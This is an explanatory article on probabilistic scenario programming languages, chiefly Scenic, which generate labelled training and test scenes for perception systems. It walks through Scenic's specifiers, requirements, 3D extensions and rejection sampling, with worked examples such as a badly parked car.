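# Probabilistic scenario programming languages for generating perception training and test scenes

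## Why scenes for perception systems are written as programs

A probabilistic scenario programming language is a language for describing families of scenes, such as cars queuing at a junction or a rover among rocks. A computer can sample as many individual scenes from one short program as an engineer asks for, and a simulator turns each of them into an image or other sensor data. Most engineers who use these languages build perception systems, the parts of a car, robot or aircraft that convert raw sensor readings into a description of what is nearby. The best-developed language of this kind is Scenic, which a group at the University of California, Berkeley first published in 2018.

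### What a detector needs

Engineers usually train modern perception systems rather than write their rules by hand. An object detector for cars, for example, takes a camera image and outputs a list of rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a category ("car") and a confidence score. To train it, engineers collect images on which someone has already drawn the correct boxes, which are the labels. A training procedure then adjusts the weights of a neural network until its boxes come close to the labels. A separate set of labelled images, not used in training, serves as the test set.

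Two numbers summarise how a detector does on a test set. Let *tp* (true positives) be the number of correct detections, *fp* (false positives) the number of predicted boxes that match no real object, and *fn* (false negatives) the number of real objects the detector missed. Then

precision = *tp* / (*tp* + *fp*)  and  recall = *tp* / (*tp* + *fn*).

Suppose the test images show ten cars and the detector returns twelve boxes, eight of them correct. Precision is 8/12, about 67%, and recall is 8/10, or 80%. The two can differ widely. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the main paper on the language, describes an image of a single car for which the detector returned three boxes, giving 33.3% precision and 100% recall. A vehicle acting on that output would not miss the car, but it might brake for cars that do not exist.

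Both figures depend on what the test set contains. If only one per cent of the cars in it appear on rainy nights, a detector that misses all of those cars loses only one percentage point of recall. An engineer needs many labelled pictures of rainy nights to measure how well the detector works on them, and also to train it for them.

Recorded driving supplies such pictures very slowly. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robotaxi company Waymo searched its logs for unusual situations, such as construction zones, debris on the road and vehicles cutting in. Automatic filters picked 6,888 of 6,391,012 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept roughly 30% of those, which left some 2,000 miles, or 0.03% of the total. Few organisations have six million miles to search. Ordinary situations can also be scarce. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous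 driving* (2026), which introduces a dataset of rare driving situations, includes night driving because 88% of scenarios take place by day.

People must then label the camera images. Johnson-Roberson, Barto and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Driving in the Matrix* that human annotation took so long that it had begun to impede progress in the field. There is also some data that nobody should collect. For example, a detector should work in the seconds before a crash, but nobody should stage crashes to photograph them.

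### Random scenes, game screenshots and hand-built scenes

Simulation avoids much of this. A computer that has placed every object in a virtual street can work out the correct boxes, so labels take almost no extra work, and a simulated accident hurts no one. The approach is still in use. *OpenLongTail* (2026), for example, synthesises rare driving events, including work zones and uncommon vehicles, as extra training data. Deciding what to put in the virtual street is the hard part.

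Fremont and colleagues give the example of a road with twelve cars. The simplest method picks each car's position and direction uniformly at random, but some cars then face sideways or backwards, and some overlap. Redrawing until every car is plausible is impractical. If a plausible car must point within 10 degrees of the direction of traffic, a random heading qualifies one time in eighteen. Twelve independent headings therefore all qualify about once in 10<sup>15</sup> draws, and even those draws could contain collisions.

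One remedy is to use existing software to arrange the traffic. Johnson-Roberson and colleagues took their images from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. They let the game's AI drive around at random while a program periodically captured the screen. The cars in the game behave sensibly because its designers programmed them to. A detector trained only on these images did better on KITTI, a benchmark of real road photographs, than the same network trained on real images with human labels. This is good evidence that a detector can learn something about real scenes from rendered ones. But the collector can't control which scenes the game produces or how often. As in Waymo's search problem, an engineer who wants images of one car half hidden behind another has to keep driving until some appear.

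The other remedy is to build the desired scene. *Beyond Grand Theft Auto V for Training, Testing and Enhancing Deep Learning* (2017) reports a purpose-built virtual environment that recreated critical cases Grand Theft Auto V could not handle, such as the 2016 Tesla crash. This approach gives complete control, but each construction is a single case. A detector that copes with one reconstructed crash may fail if the truck is another colour or the sun is lower, and a detector trained on it may memorise it. An engineer who wants a thousand variants must decide what may vary, by how much, and what has to stay fixed, then write a program that states those decisions precisely enough for a computer to act on them.

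### A distribution written as a program

Probabilistic programs, which already existed, were the right kind of program for describing scenes. In *Probabilistic Programming*, Gordon, Henzinger and colleagues (2014) define them as ordinary programs that can also draw values at random from a distribution and impose conditions on those values. Their first example tosses two fair coins, so each of the four outcomes has probability 1/4. Requiring at least one head rules out two tails, which raises the probability of each remaining outcome to 1/3 and the expected number of heads from 1 to 4/3. Gordon and colleagues remark that the purpose of a probabilistic program is to specify a distribution, rather than to be run like an ordinary program.

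Put cars in place of coins and the idea carries over directly. A *scene* is one concrete arrangement of objects, with all their properties and the global conditions, such as the weather, fixed. A *scenario* is a distribution over scenes and, where things move, over how the objects behave. The text that defines a scenario is a *scenario program*. (Usage varies a little. Seshia, Kim and Fremont (2020), in a tutorial on Scenic, also call a single scene a "concrete spatial scenario".) Here is about the smallest scenario program that is of any use:

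```
ego = new Car
new Car
```

The first of these two lines creates the *ego*, the object from whose viewpoint the simulator renders the scene, usually the vehicle under test. The second creates another car. A line above them loads a simulator library, the file that defines what a `Car` is and where the roads are in a particular simulator. The 2022 paper omits the word `new`, but current versions of the language include it, as in the Scenic tutorial for CARLA, a driving simulator.

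Neither line gives a position, a direction or a colour, so these come from defaults in the library. In the library that Fremont and colleagues wrote for *Grand Theft Auto V*, a car's default position is a uniformly random point on the road, and its default heading is the direction of traffic at that point. Its model is one of thirteen, with equal chances, and its colour follows statistics on real cars. The language itself also requires objects to lie inside the mapped area, not intersect, and be visible from the ego. One run might yield a white car a short way ahead on a straight road at noon, and the next a dark one crossing a junction in the rain. The ban on intersections prevents two cars from occupying the same place, and the default heading prevents cars from facing backwards, which were the two defects of the twelve-car example.

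According to the Scenic tutorial, a program with no random choices gives the same scene on every run. All the variety comes from the distributions, which are the engineer's assumptions. For example, a program might place cars uniformly over the road network, though real cars are not distributed that way. Writing an assumption as code does not make it true, but it lets colleagues find it and object to it.

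Fremont and colleagues argue for describing a family of scenes with a program rather than a grammar or a list of constraints. A grammar, a set of rules for building a scene piece by piece, gives close control over each piece but makes it awkward to enforce a property of the whole scene, such as that no two objects overlap. A list of constraints handles such properties easily but is often hard to write. A probabilistic program can build objects step by step and then impose conditions on the result.

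### From one scene to very many

Scenario programs differ enormously in how much they leave open. Fremont and colleagues lay them out along a spectrum:

| Kind of scenario | Example |
|---|---|
| One concrete scene | a car at 1.2 m × 4 m |
| A scene with noise added | a car near 1.2 m × 4 m |
| A structured scenario | a badly parked car |
| A generic scenario | a car on the road |

An engineer can start with a concrete scene, such as one in which the detector is known to fail, and generalize it by adding random noise to positions and angles, or start with a generic scenario and add conditions one at a time. Fremont and colleagues think scenarios between these extremes are probably the most useful. "A badly parked car", for example, covers many streets, kerbs and vehicles, but every scene it produces helps answer the same question. Their example of bumper-to-bumper traffic takes about twenty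 lines of code.

The most general programs can describe a system's whole operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which its makers intend it to work.

### From program to labelled image

Suppose an engineer has written a program for badly parked cars on rainy nights. The language's sampler runs it and returns one scene as data, such as a particular model of car at specific coordinates, 14 degrees out of line with the kerb, at 23:40, in rain. An interface layer translates the data into the simulator's format. The simulator places the objects, sets the time and weather, and renders the view from the ego's camera. Because the parked car's position and size are known exactly, software can compute its bounding box without a human annotator. The image and its label go into a training or test set, and the sampler draws the next scene. In experiments by Fremont and colleagues,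 sampling a scene and rendering an image from it took at most several seconds.

Very little of this chain is specific to cars or to one game. Connecting a new simulator requires writing a library of object types and map geometry, and an interface layer. The same procedure can then produce camera images, laser-scanner point clouds, or the trajectories of moving vehicles. Fremont and colleagues have used it with a Boeing aircraft navigation system in a flight simulator, and with a simulated Mars rover that must pass through a bottleneck in a field of rocks to reach its goal.

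An engineer can add the synthetic images to a set of real photographs to fill a gap, or use them only to test a detector trained without synthetic images. In the second case, a poor score is harder to interpret, because the detector may be failing because of the rendering rather than the parked car.

Fremont and colleagues use the method in three ways. The simplest is testing under chosen conditions. An engineer can write one program for sunny noons and another for rainy midnights, generate a test set from each, and compare precision and recall. Conditions that are rare on real roads are no harder to generate than common ones. An engineer without a particular condition in mind can write a very general program, even one that covers the whole operational design domain (ODD), and search the scenes it generates for failures.

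When training on rare events, the engineer already suspects that the system handles a case poorly, such as cars that partly hide one another, and generates enough examples to make that case more common in the training set than it is on the road.

Writing scenes as programs also helps engineers debug a detector. When the detector fails on an image, an engineer can write a program that reproduces the scene, then vary a few of its features at a time. For the single car that was detected as three, Fremont and colleagues varied the model and colour in one program, the background in another, and the car's position and angle in a third, then compared the detector's precision on each batch. Screenshots from a game do not allow this, because the engineer cannot recreate the same picture with a different car in it. Once the cause is clear, the engineer can write a broader program around it to generate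 new training images that are not all near-copies of the original failure.

Scenario programs also have a more ambitious use in formal analysis, which needs a model of the world around the system being analyzed. A scenario program provides that model. Combining it with the system gives a closed program, about which one could in principle prove properties.

### Earlier languages for graphics

Probabilistic languages were used to generate shapes and scenes before Scenic. Ritchie's *Quicksand* (2014) presented a system for artists who write programs to generate content for games and films. In one example, a program assembles spaceships from boxes and attaches wings and fins at random, while the user sets the proportions the finished ship should have. The system was meant for design, so a good result was a ship that looked good.

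A year later, *Picture*, by Kulkarni, Kohli and colleagues, reversed the process by inferring a scene from an image. A Picture program for faces randomly chooses a nose, eyes, lips and outline, along with a light source and a camera position, then renders the face and compares it with a photograph. An inference engine revises these choices until the rendering resembles the photograph, and the final choices describe the face in 3D. Without the comparison, the same code generates random faces, but Picture's developers wanted it for inference.

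Fremont and colleagues describe Picture and Quicksand as in some sense the languages most closely related to Scenic, though neither has special syntax for geometry. To their knowledge, nobody had used a probabilistic programming language to generate tests before. They acknowledge that they could have built Scenic as a library on top of an existing language, but phrases such as "left of the kerb by half a metre" would have been clumsy to express. Creating a separate language also let them rule out certain constructs and so sample scenes faster. They first described Scenic in a Berkeley technical report in April 2018, then published a revised version in 2019 at PLDI, the main conference on programming language design and implementation. Both versions dealt with static scenes. The 2022 paper extended the language to moving objects and to scenarios made by combining simpler ones.

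## How a scenario program describes a scene

Fremont and colleagues describe a badly parked car in four statements. Their program picks a random point on the kerb within the ego's view, places a car half a metre to the left of that point, and turns the car 10 to 20 degrees out of line with the road. In version 3 of the language (the current release is Scenic 3.1.1) it looks like this:

```
ego = new Car
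spot = new OrientedPoint on visible curb
badAngle = Uniform(1.0, -1.0) * Range(10, 20) deg
new Car left of spot by 0.5,
    facing badAngle relative to roadDirection
```

A line above these loads the simulator library for *Grand Theft Auto V*, which defines `Car`, `curb` and `roadDirection`.

### Classes, regions and directions

The line `ego = new Car` creates an object of the class `Car`. A class lists the properties that all objects of one kind have and gives each property a default value. The Scenic tutorial prints a slightly simplified version of the library's definition:

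```
class Car:
    position: new Point on road
    heading: roadDirection at self.position
    width: self.model.width
    length: self.model.length
    model: CarModel.defaultModel()
    requireVisible: True
```

Here `road` is a *region*, or set of points, containing every point of the map that lies on a road. `roadDirection` is a *vector field*, which assigns a direction to each point, in this case the direction of traffic. The first two defaults use them to place a car at a random point on the road and face it along the traffic, as the earlier two-line program required. `self` refers to the object under construction, so one default can depend on another. For example, a car's width and length come from its model, which is chosen at random. Scenic evaluates the defaults afresh for every object, so the ego and the parked car may be different models.

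The core of the language contains only general geometric notions such as points, regions and fields; roads and cars come from the library.

`curb` is also a region, and its preferred orientation is the road direction. `visible curb` is the part the ego can see, which under this library's settings is the part within 30 metres and inside an 80-degree field of view. `on visible curb` picks a random point from that part.

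The result, `spot`, is an `OrientedPoint`, a position with a direction attached. The program uses it only as a reference for positioning objects, and it does not appear in the finished scene. `spot` points along the road because it takes its direction from the kerb's preferred orientation. In its local coordinate system, "ahead" runs along the kerb and "left" runs out into the road, so the same line of code works whichever way the street runs.

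The next statement draws the angle. `Range(10, 20)` draws a number uniformly between 10 and 20, and `Uniform(1.0, -1.0)` picks one of the two listed values. Their product is an angle of 10 to 20 degrees to one side or the other. Scenic also offers weighted choices among listed values and normal distributions, with or without cutoff limits on the latter. Users can define other distributions.

A variable in Scenic holds the result of one draw. If a program sets `x = Range(0, 1)` and then forms the pair `(x, x)`, the pair always lies on the diagonal of the unit square. Likewise, two cars that both face `badAngle` would be crooked by the same amount. To avoid this, an engineer can write the expression twice or, for a basic distribution such as `Range`, call `resample`, which makes an independent draw.

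The last statement places the car and turns it. The operator `relative to` makes `badAngle` a deviation from the local road direction. Scenic measures headings anticlockwise from north, so with `facing badAngle` alone, every parked car would point roughly north, whichever way its street ran. The road direction varies from place to place, so `badAngle relative to roadDirection` has no value until the car has a position.

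### Specifiers

The phrases `left of spot by 0.5` and `facing badAngle relative to roadDirection` are *specifiers*. Fremont and colleagues designed them around the many ways people describe where something is. A car may be 3 metres west of a taxi, 3 metres to the taxi's left, one lane to its left, 10 metres behind it as seen from the camera, or 10 metres further along a curving road. These descriptions all mean different things. If the taxi stands at an angle to the road, its own left differs from the direction of the next lane, and following a bend for 10 metres leads to a different point than going 10 metres straight ahead.

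Such descriptions also draw on other properties of the object. An object's position in Scenic is its centre. If the side of a car is to be half a metre from the kerb, its centre must be half a metre plus half the car's width away. The width depends on the model, which is random. In an ordinary object-oriented language, as Fremont and colleagues point out, a programmer would have to work out the position first, roughly like this:

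```
chosen = Car.default_models.draw()
centre = point_left_of(curb, 0.5 + chosen.width / 2)
parked = Car(centre, chosen)
```

This works, but the programmer has to sample the model before creating the car, mention it twice, and look up a class default that the class should handle itself. A helper function such as `CarLeftOfBy(curb, 0.5)` would hide these steps, but the programmer would then want another helper for a car of a fixed model, another for a car with an unusual width, and so on for every combination.

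A specifier separates these concerns. Formally, it is a function that takes the values of zero or more properties, its *dependencies*, and returns values for one or more other properties. It can return some of them *optionally*, so another specifier may override them. The table gives a few examples as the 2022 paper defines them, for a flat world in which a single angle, the heading, determines an object's orientation.

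| Specifier | Needs | Sets | Sets optionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| `with model M` | nothing | model | |
| `at (x, y)` | nothing | position | |
| `on curb` | nothing | position | heading |
| `left of spot by 0.5` | width | position | heading |
| `left of (x, y) by 0.5` | width, heading | position | |
| `facing 30 deg` | nothing | heading | |
| `facing roadDirection` | position | heading | |

`left of spot` means to the left relative to the direction `spot` faces. A pair of coordinates has no direction, so `left of (x, y)` needs the car's heading to determine which side is left.

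For the parked car, the function is easy to write down. Let **s** be the position of `spot`, θ its heading, *w* the car's width and *d* the distance after `by`. Then

position = **s** + *R*(θ) · (−(*d* + *w*/2), 0),

where *R*(θ) rotates a vector anticlockwise by θ. The vector in brackets points directly left in the coordinate system of `spot`, and the rotation converts it to map coordinates.

### Resolving the specifiers

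The specifiers in a statement can be written in any order, so the engineer could put the `facing` phrase first without changing the result. Scenic works out the order of evaluation in five steps, which go as follows for the badly parked car.

1. Scenic checks whether two specifiers set the same property non-optionally. Here `left of` sets the position and `facing` sets the heading. `left of` also supplies a heading, but only optionally, so there is no conflict. A statement such as `new Car at (3, 5), left of spot` would stop with an ambiguity error, because it gives the car two positions.
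2. Scenic gathers all the properties that the car will have. These are the ones that the specifiers set and the ones that the class defines, such as width, length, model and colour.
3. Scenic pairs each property with one source. A non-optional specifier comes before an optional one, and an optional one before the class default. Three sources offer a heading, and `facing` takes precedence over the other two. The default position, a random point on the road, drops out in favour of `left of`. Width, length, model and colour keep their defaults.
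4. Scenic builds a graph with an arrow from each source to every other source that needs its result. The main chain runs from model to width to position to heading. If the arrows form a loop anywhere, Scenic reports an error.
5. Scenic sorts the graph so that each source comes after everything it depends on (a *topological sort*), then evaluates the sources in that order.

Suppose Scenic picks a saloon 2 metres wide. It places the car's centre 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 metres from the kerb, looks up the road direction at that point and adds the bad angle to it. If the engineer adds `with model CarModel.models['BUS']` and the bus is 2.5 metres wide, the centre moves out to 1.75 metres with no other change to the program.

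Fremont and colleagues also give a statement that fails at step 4. In current syntax it reads:

```
new Car left of (0, 0), facing roadDirection
```

Scenic needs this car's heading to place it, because a bare coordinate has no left side. But it needs the car's position to find the heading, because the road direction varies over the map, so it can't compute either one first. Deleting the `facing` phrase would not help with this library, since a car's default heading also depends on the road direction at the car's position. Some placement might well satisfy both phrases, but Scenic only evaluates functions in order and does not solve equations. The badly parked car avoids this circular dependency because it is placed left of an `OrientedPoint`, which has its own heading.

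### Requirements

Scenic's built-in requirements, not the program itself, prevent the parked car from overlapping the ego. Up to version 2, Scenic required objects to avoid collisions, stay within the *workspace* (the region that the library makes available), and be visible from the ego. The visibility rule ensures that every object affects the rendered image. Version 3 no longer applies it by default, according to Scenic's release notes. The *Grand Theft Auto V* library restores it for cars with the line `requireVisible: True`, so all three conditions still hold for the parked car. An engineer can also allow collisions for a single object, as the tutorial's Mars scenario does for the ground so that rocks can sit slightly embedded in it.

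These requirements can interact with the rest of a program in ways that are easy to miss. `left of spot by 0.5` leaves a gap of half a metre only if the car is parallel to the kerb, but the `facing` phrase then turns the car about its centre. At an angle α, a car of width *w* and length *l* reaches (*w*/2) cos α + (*l*/2) sin α from its centre towards the kerb. For a car 2 metres wide and 4.5 metres long, this exceeds the 1.5 metres between its centre and the kerb once α passes about 14 degrees, so a corner hangs over the kerb. In Fremont and colleagues' case study, cars must lie within the road. If the road region ends at the kerb line, the sampler discards those scenes, and the remaining cars are closer to parallel with the kerb than `Range(10, 20)` suggests. A bus 2.5 metres wide and 12 metres long would break the requirement at every angle in the range, so the program with `with model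 CarModel.models['BUS']` could never produce a scene. A larger gap would fix this, but an engineer has to look at the sampled scenes or do this calculation to notice the problem.

Engineers can add conditions of their own with `require`. Fremont and colleagues use one to get a car 20 to 40 metres ahead that is coming roughly towards the camera:

```
ego = new Car
car2 = new Car offset by (Range(-10, 10), Range(20, 40)),
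    facing roadDirection, with viewAngle 30 deg
require car2 can see ego
```

`offset by` measures from the ego, with the sideways distance first and the forward distance second. The second car has a view cone 30 degrees wide, so it can see the ego only if it points within 15 degrees of it. (Their version omits `facing roadDirection`, because in version 2 the car followed the road by default. In version 3, `offset by` gives a new object the ego's orientation unless another specifier overrides it, as Scenic's *Specifiers Reference* sets out.)

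This scene would be awkward to get by construction alone, because the engineer would have to find every place on the map where an oncoming car could stand 20 to 40 metres ahead, which rules out one-way streets, and put the ego only there. With `require`, the ego can start anywhere on the road. The sampler discards scenes that fail the requirement and, as Scenic's *Scene Generation* explains, rescales the probabilities of the rest, as ruling out two tails did for the pair of coins. A *soft* requirement, such as `require[0.5] car2 can see ego`, only has to hold with at least the stated probability.

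A requirement can also narrow a scenario that someone else wrote. The tutorial imports a general scenario with a taxi in it and, without changing the original file, adds one line that requires the taxi to be on Fifth Avenue.

### Time, weather and noise

Some features of a scene, such as the weather, belong to no object. A `param` statement sets them for the whole scene. These two lines, added to the program above, put the badly parked car in the rain at some time between eight in the evening and midnight:

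```
param time = Range(20, 24) * 60
param weather = 'RAIN'
```

The *Grand Theft Auto V* library measures time in minutes after midnight and offers 14 types of weather. Scenic does not interpret either parameter. It samples their values and passes them to the simulator, so an engineer can put a distribution on any setting that a simulator exposes.

Sometimes an engineer starts from a scene that already exists and wants variations on it. The `mutate` statement provides them. Fremont and colleagues wrote the following program for the image in which their detector returned three boxes for a single car (with the syntax updated):

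```
param time = 12 * 60
param weather = 'EXTRASUNNY'
ego = new EgoCar at (-628.7878, -540.6067),
    facing -359.1691 deg
new Car at (-625.4444, -530.7654), facing 8.2872 deg,
    with model CarModel.models['DOMINATOR'],
    with color CarColor.byteToReal([187, 162, 157])
mutate
```

Without its last line, this program has no random element and reproduces the original scene exactly, with one car about ten metres from the camera at noon in bright sun. With `mutate`, Scenic adds Gaussian noise to the position and heading of both cars, with default standard deviations of one metre and five degrees. `mutate taxi by 2` would apply the noise only to an object called `taxi` and double the standard deviations.

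Scenic adds the noise after running the rest of the program and before checking the requirements, so a mutated car still cannot overlap another car or leave the road. Mutating one object also does not move others placed relative to it, because their positions are already set. If a program parks a car one metre to the left of a taxi and then mutates only the taxi, the car stays where it was and the gap changes. To move the two together, the engineer has to randomize the taxi's original position.

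### No branching on random values

Scenic looks much like Python apart from its special syntax, with functions, loops and `if` statements. But no `if` or loop may depend on a random value, except in the code that controls moving objects. Fremont and colleagues call this Scenic's major restriction compared with other probabilistic languages of its type. It means an engineer cannot write "if it is raining, add a second car" when the weather is random, or let a random number decide how many cars to create.

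Programs can often work around this. The parked-car program, for example, multiplies the angle by a random choice of 1 or −1, where a Python programmer might have used an `if` with a random condition. Scenic also lets a program choose a random element from a list that is itself random, such as a section of a randomly chosen lane, and filter the list by a condition first. But there is no equally direct way to create a random number of objects. The simplest solution is to write a variant of the program for each number.

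In return, the structure of a scene is known in advance. The program executes the same statements on every run, so each scene contains the same objects with the same dependencies between them, and only the values differ. Software can therefore analyse the program before sampling any scenes. For example, it can calculate that a car's centre must lie some minimum distance inside the edge of the road and exclude the strip where no car would fit, so that sampling wastes fewer attempts. This analysis would be much harder if `if` statements could depend on random values, because the program could then place its cars quite differently from one run to the next.

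Scenic's designers had two reasons for not making it a library, faster sampling and notation. The case for notation is less clear-cut, because a Python library could represent each specifier as an object and run the same five steps on them. The parked car might then be written as `Car(LeftOf(spot, 0.5), Facing(RelativeTo(badAngle, roadDirection)))`, which programmers could work with. But the person best able to spot problems in a parking scenario may know about parking and not write Python, and that person can read `left of spot by 0.5`.

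### Three dimensions in version 3

Until version 3, Scenic treated the world as two-dimensional. That was adequate for most driving, but it ruled out realistic scenes for aircraft and submarines and caused problems indoors. *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner under a table. The two overlap when seen from above, so Scenic 2 would have discarded the scene as a collision. Version 3 gives objects three coordinates and their real shapes, and much of its new syntax deals with orientation.

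In two dimensions, one angle specifies which way an object faces. In three dimensions, Scenic uses three angles, as in aviation. *Yaw* turns the object left or right, *pitch* tips its nose up or down, and *roll* tilts it to one side. Scenic applies them in that order, each about the object's own axes as they stand after the previous rotation. An engineer can therefore point an aeroplane at a runway with yaw and pitch, then add roll without changing the direction it points.

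Scenic measures the three angles relative to a property called `parentOrientation`, which lines up with the map by default, but many specifiers change it. For example, `new Object ahead of plane by 100` puts the new object 100 metres in front of the plane and sets its `parentOrientation` to the plane's orientation. Adding `with roll 180 deg` then turns the object upside down relative to the plane, whatever the plane's orientation.

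Some existing phrases became ambiguous in the move to three dimensions. An aeroplane "facing toward" a runway may be flying level in the runway's direction or pointing its nose down at it. In version 3, `facing toward` sets only the yaw, and a new specifier, `facing directly toward`, sets the pitch as well.

In version 2, the phrase `on` placed an object's centre at a random point in a region, so a chair placed on a floor would sink halfway into it. Vin and colleagues therefore gave every object a base point, by default the centre of its underside, and `on` now puts that point on the surface. A class for paintings could move the base point to the centre of the back, so that `on` would hang the painting on a wall.

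On uneven ground, placing an object may take two specifiers. Suppose one car should be 10 metres ahead of another on a bumpy mountain road. `ahead of` gives the right distance but may leave the car buried in the slope or hanging above it, while `on road` puts the car on the surface but at a random place. Under the old rules, the two specifiers could not both set the car's position. Version 3 of Scenic makes `on` a *modifying specifier*. If another specifier has already given the object a position, `on` projects that position onto the surface. `on` is currently the only modifying specifier, and Scenic does not allow two modifications of the same property.

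Combining specifiers like this creates more competition over orientation, and the old distinction between optional and non-optional was too coarse to settle it. Version 3 replaces it with numbered priorities. Priority 1 is the highest, and nothing can override it. Vin and colleagues illustrate the rule with a tilted cube in mid-air and a chair on the floor beneath it:

```
new Chair below air_cube, on floor
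```

`below` sets the chair's position with priority 1 and its parent orientation with priority 3. `on` then moves the chair down to the floor and sets the parent orientation with priority 2. Since 2 takes precedence over 3, the chair stands upright on the floor rather than tilted like the cube. Without `on floor`, it would hang directly under the cube at the same tilt. To choose another orientation, an engineer can write `with parentOrientation` and a value, which has priority 1.

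The five steps of resolution remain, with small changes. Scenic now reports an ambiguity when two specifiers set the same property at the same priority. In the third step, it picks the highest-priority specifier for each property and adds at most one modifier.

Vin and colleagues also replaced the parser, which reads the program text. The old one was built on top of Python's parser, so the designers had to accept some unnatural rules about which operators apply first, and error messages could point to the wrong part of a program. The new parser is built from a formal grammar, and while writing that grammar the developers found ambiguities in the language that nobody had noticed. Version 3 also requires the word `new` to create an object. In version 2, `Car` alone created a car, so it was hard to tell whether `[Car, Bicycle, Pedestrian]` was a list of three classes or an instruction to create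 three objects.

Most old programs need only small edits, such as adding `new` or replacing `with heading 30 deg` with `facing 30 deg`. A few phrases look the same but now mean something different. In version 2, `new Car left of taxi by 1` measured the metre from the taxi's centre, contrary to the documentation. Version 3 measures it from the taxi's side. If the taxi is 2 metres wide, the same line leaves a one-metre gap in version 3 and no gap in version 2.

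## How scenes are sampled from a program

Each run of a scenario program makes a series of random choices. For the badly parked car, the library picks a model with probability 1/13, and the program picks a side with probability 1/2 and an angle with density 1/10 per degree. Multiplying these values for all the choices in a run gives the run's probability, or its probability density if any choice is continuous. To get the scenario's distribution, Fremont and colleagues discard the runs that break a requirement and rescale the probabilities of the rest.

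In symbols, a run *r* whose choices have probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>, …, *p*<sub>n</sub> starts with probability

*p*(*r*) = *p*<sub>1</sub> · *p*<sub>2</sub> · … · *p*<sub>n</sub>.

Let *a* be the total probability of the runs that meet all the requirements. Each of those runs has its original probability *p*(*r*) divided by *a*, and every other run gets probability zero. Fremont and colleagues illustrate this with a program that sets `x = Range(0, 1)` and adds `require x > 0.5`. Without the requirement, *x* is uniform between 0 and 1 with density 1. The requirement holds with probability 0.5, so *a* = 0.5, and *x* becomes uniform between 0.5 and 1 with density 1/0.5 = 2.

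### Side effects of a requirement

A requirement can change the distribution of properties that it doesn't refer to. Suppose the badly parked vehicle is equally likely to be a saloon or the 12-metre bus that always overhangs the kerb, and the program requires vehicles to stay on the road. Sampling rejects every scene with the bus, so every accepted scene contains a saloon.

The two-line program from the start, `ego = new Car` followed by `new Car`, also makes wide roads and junctions appear in the images more often than their share of the map, although neither line specifies this. By default, the ego is equally likely to be anywhere on the road, but the second car must be visible from the ego. A randomly placed car is more likely to be visible from a spot with more road in view, such as a wide road or a junction, so a spot with twice as much road in view is twice as likely to be the ego's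 position.

To avoid the effect, an engineer can write `new Car on visible road`, which picks the second car's position from the part of the road in view. The ego's position then no longer depends on how much road is in view, and it stays close to uniform apart from the effects of other requirements. Both programs could be described as "a car in view of the ego", but they define different distributions.

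### Soft requirements

Fremont and colleagues interpret a soft requirement, `require[p] B`, as making the condition *B* a hard requirement with probability *p* and ignoring it otherwise. They write that this clearly guarantees that *B* holds with probability at least *p*, but that depends on whether the sampler repeats the random choice after a failed attempt.

Let *q* be the probability that *B* holds anyway, among scenes that meet all the other requirements. If the sampler tosses the coin once and keeps the result until it finds a valid scene, *B* is certain after heads and has probability *q* after tails. Overall, *B* holds with probability

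*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*.

If the sampler instead tosses the coin again for every attempt, it discards attempts only when the coin says to enforce *B*, so enforced scenes become rarer among the survivors. A fraction *q* of all attempts satisfy *B* and survive whatever the coin says. Another (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) break *B* but survive because the coin came up tails. Among the survivors, *B* therefore holds with probability

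*q* / (*q* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)) = *q* / (1 − *p* + *pq*).

With *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.1, the two procedures give 0.55 and 0.18. Tossing again each time meets the minimum only if *q* is at least *p*/(1 + *p*), which is one third in this example.

Read literally, the formal definition in Fremont and colleagues' appendix gives the lower figure, because it treats the coin toss as one more random choice in the run, then discards failed runs and rescales the probabilities of the rest. According to Scenic's documentation, the released tool instead decides which requirements to enforce before it starts sampling the next scene. If it rejects an attempt, it retries from the step after that decision, so the result of the coin toss stays the same. Scenic therefore produces the 0.55, which satisfies the promise.

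However, *p* is only the minimum probability of *B*. An engineer who wants *B* in exactly half of the scenes has to estimate *q* by sampling without the requirement, then set *p* to (0.5 − *q*)/(1 − *q*), which is about 0.44 for *q* = 0.1.

*Control improvisation*, a theoretical framework for building random generators, generalizes this combination of requirements. The generator's outputs must always satisfy a hard constraint, satisfy a soft constraint with a stated probability, and be sufficiently random, for instance with no single output being too likely. Fremont and colleagues describe sampling from a Scenic program as an extension of this problem. The program's ordinary statements define a full distribution, which replaces the general randomness requirement.

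### Drawing and discarding

Scenic draws from the distribution by *rejection sampling*. It draws values for all the random choices, checks the requirements, and starts again if any requirement fails. If *a* is the probability that an attempt meets all the requirements, the chance of getting a particular valid run *r* on the first attempt is *p*(*r*), on the second (1 − *a*)*p*(*r*), on the third (1 − *a*)<sup>2</sup>*p*(*r*), and so on. These add up to *p*(*r*)/*a*, which is exactly the probability *r* should have. Each accepted scene is also independent of earlier ones, unless the program takes some parameters from an external sampler that learns from earlier failures.

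The method is exact for any requirement a computer can check, but it can be slow. If a fraction *a* of attempts succeed, a scene takes 1/*a* attempts on average. In the two-line program, if the map has 15 kilometres of road and the ego sees about 30 metres of it, the second car lands in view about once in 500 attempts.

For a very similar program, Fremont and colleagues write `new Car visible`, which draws the car's position from the ego's field of view. They note that the word `visible` is redundant but helps the sampler. Under the *Grand Theft Auto V* library's settings, the field of view covers about 630 square metres, and some 210 of them are road in this example. One attempt in three now puts the car on the road. The distribution does not change, because the field of view has the same area wherever the ego stands. (The area of visible road does vary, which is why `on visible road` gives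 a different distribution.)

The total time also depends on how long each attempt takes. Vin and colleagues made Scenic 3 check collisions and containment using the objects' 3D shapes, and check visibility by tracing rays that other objects can block. These checks take more computation than comparing rectangles on a flat map. Scenic's source code includes a collision test that covers all the objects at once, so the sampler can reject a scene that fails it without testing every pair.

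Moving scenes can waste the most computation when they are rejected. For example, a program may require that a car eventually enters a junction. If the car never does, the sampler has to run the simulation to the end before discarding it.

### Pruning

Some attempts are bound to fail, and Scenic can use geometry to rule them out before sampling starts. It first compiles the program into a graph whose nodes are the random expressions and whose edges show which expressions depend on which. The sampler draws the basic random values first, then computes the expressions that depend on them. Since the program cannot branch on random values, the compiler can search this graph for patterns such as "a uniformly random point in this region". When it finds one, it can replace the region with a smaller one that leaves out points that are bound to fail. Fremont and colleagues call this *pruning*.

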